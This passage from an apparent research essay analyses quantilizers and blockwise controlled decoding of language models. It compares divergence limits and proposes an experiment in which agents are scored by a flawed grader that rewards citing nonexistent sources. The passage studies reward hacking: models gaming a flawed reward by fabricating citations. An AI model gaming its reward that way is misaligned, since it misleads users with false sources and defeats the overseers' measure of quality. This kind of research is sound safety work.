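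*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) tests a method that tries to raise the lowest of several reward scores. The method works in blocks of 16 tokens, or word fragments. The table compares the paper's reported limits on divergence with the limit for a single choice among $K$ complete answers.

| Versions per choice, $K$ | Divergence limit for one choice of a whole answer | Reported divergence limit with blocks | Lowest reward with blocks |
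|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 nats | 2.87 nats | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 9.43 nats | 0.95 |
| 8 | 1.20 nats | 18.11 nats | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 27.73 nats | 1.27 |

The ratio between the two limits is about 15 in every row, so a typical answer had about 15 blocks. With $K=16$, the limit on amplification is $16^{15}$, about a billion billion, which is too high to offer any protection. Mudgal and colleagues considered only divergences below 10 nats because they expected models to show significant signs of overfitting to the reward beyond that point.

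They also varied the block size. When they rewarded helpful and harmless replies, smaller blocks generally did worse at the same divergence limit. Choosing by blocks also did worse than choosing among complete replies in the main test, although it matched it when they repeated the test with a different language model. The twenty-plan example would lead us to expect a shortfall, since a single cut over complete plans did better there than repeated cuts with the same amplification. But the comparison uses upper limits on divergence for both methods. If the limit overstates the divergence more for small blocks than for large ones, some of the apparent disadvantage isn't real.

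Choosing by blocks also differs from redrawing. A quantilizer that redraws ranks complete continuations, whereas a block scorer compares the average results after each block and picks the better block, however small the difference. In the earlier task with ten yes-or-no steps, suppose a perfect scorer chooses between two sampled answers at each step. The agent answers yes unless both samples are no, so it says yes three times in four. It completes the best plan in about one run in 18, whichever step counts most, while the redrawing quantilizer's rate ranged from every run to one in 512, depending on the order of the steps. The results for language models are therefore closer to those of an agent that makes a separate cut on every action. They confirm that the effects of repeated selection accumulate in a real system, but a redrawing quantilizer might drift more or less than these models do.

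### A direct test

Simulating the twenty plans would only check the arithmetic. A useful experiment needs a learned base distribution and a utility estimate with real errors, because an agent that tries to keep its threshold might fail in practice.

A language model could supply both. The model's ordinary answers to a task would be the base distribution, and a scoring program with a known flaw would supply the written utility. Suppose the flaw gives top marks to answers that use a certain trick, such as citing a source that doesn't exist, and the model uses the trick in 1% of its ordinary answers. The researchers would divide each answer into four blocks and compare three agents with $q=0.2$:

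- One draws a complete answer from the best fifth and keeps it.
- Another draws a complete continuation after every block, each time from the best fifth of the continuations still open.
- The last also draws again after every block, but accepts any continuation that meets the original threshold.

The researchers would then count how often each agent uses the trick. The first should use it in at most 5% of its answers. For the second, two cuts raise that limit to 25%, and three raise it above 100%. The third should match the first if it can estimate its threshold accurately. The researchers would need about 430 answers from each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 5% and 10% at the usual 5% significance level.

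The researchers should also vary how early the model commits to the trick. If the first block usually reveals whether the model will use it, redrawing should raise the rate sharply. If only the last block determines this, the second agent should use the trick no more often than the first. Finally, they could interrupt the agents at random moments and make them resume. An increase in the third agent's rate would show that remembering a threshold isn't enough in practice, although it is in theory.
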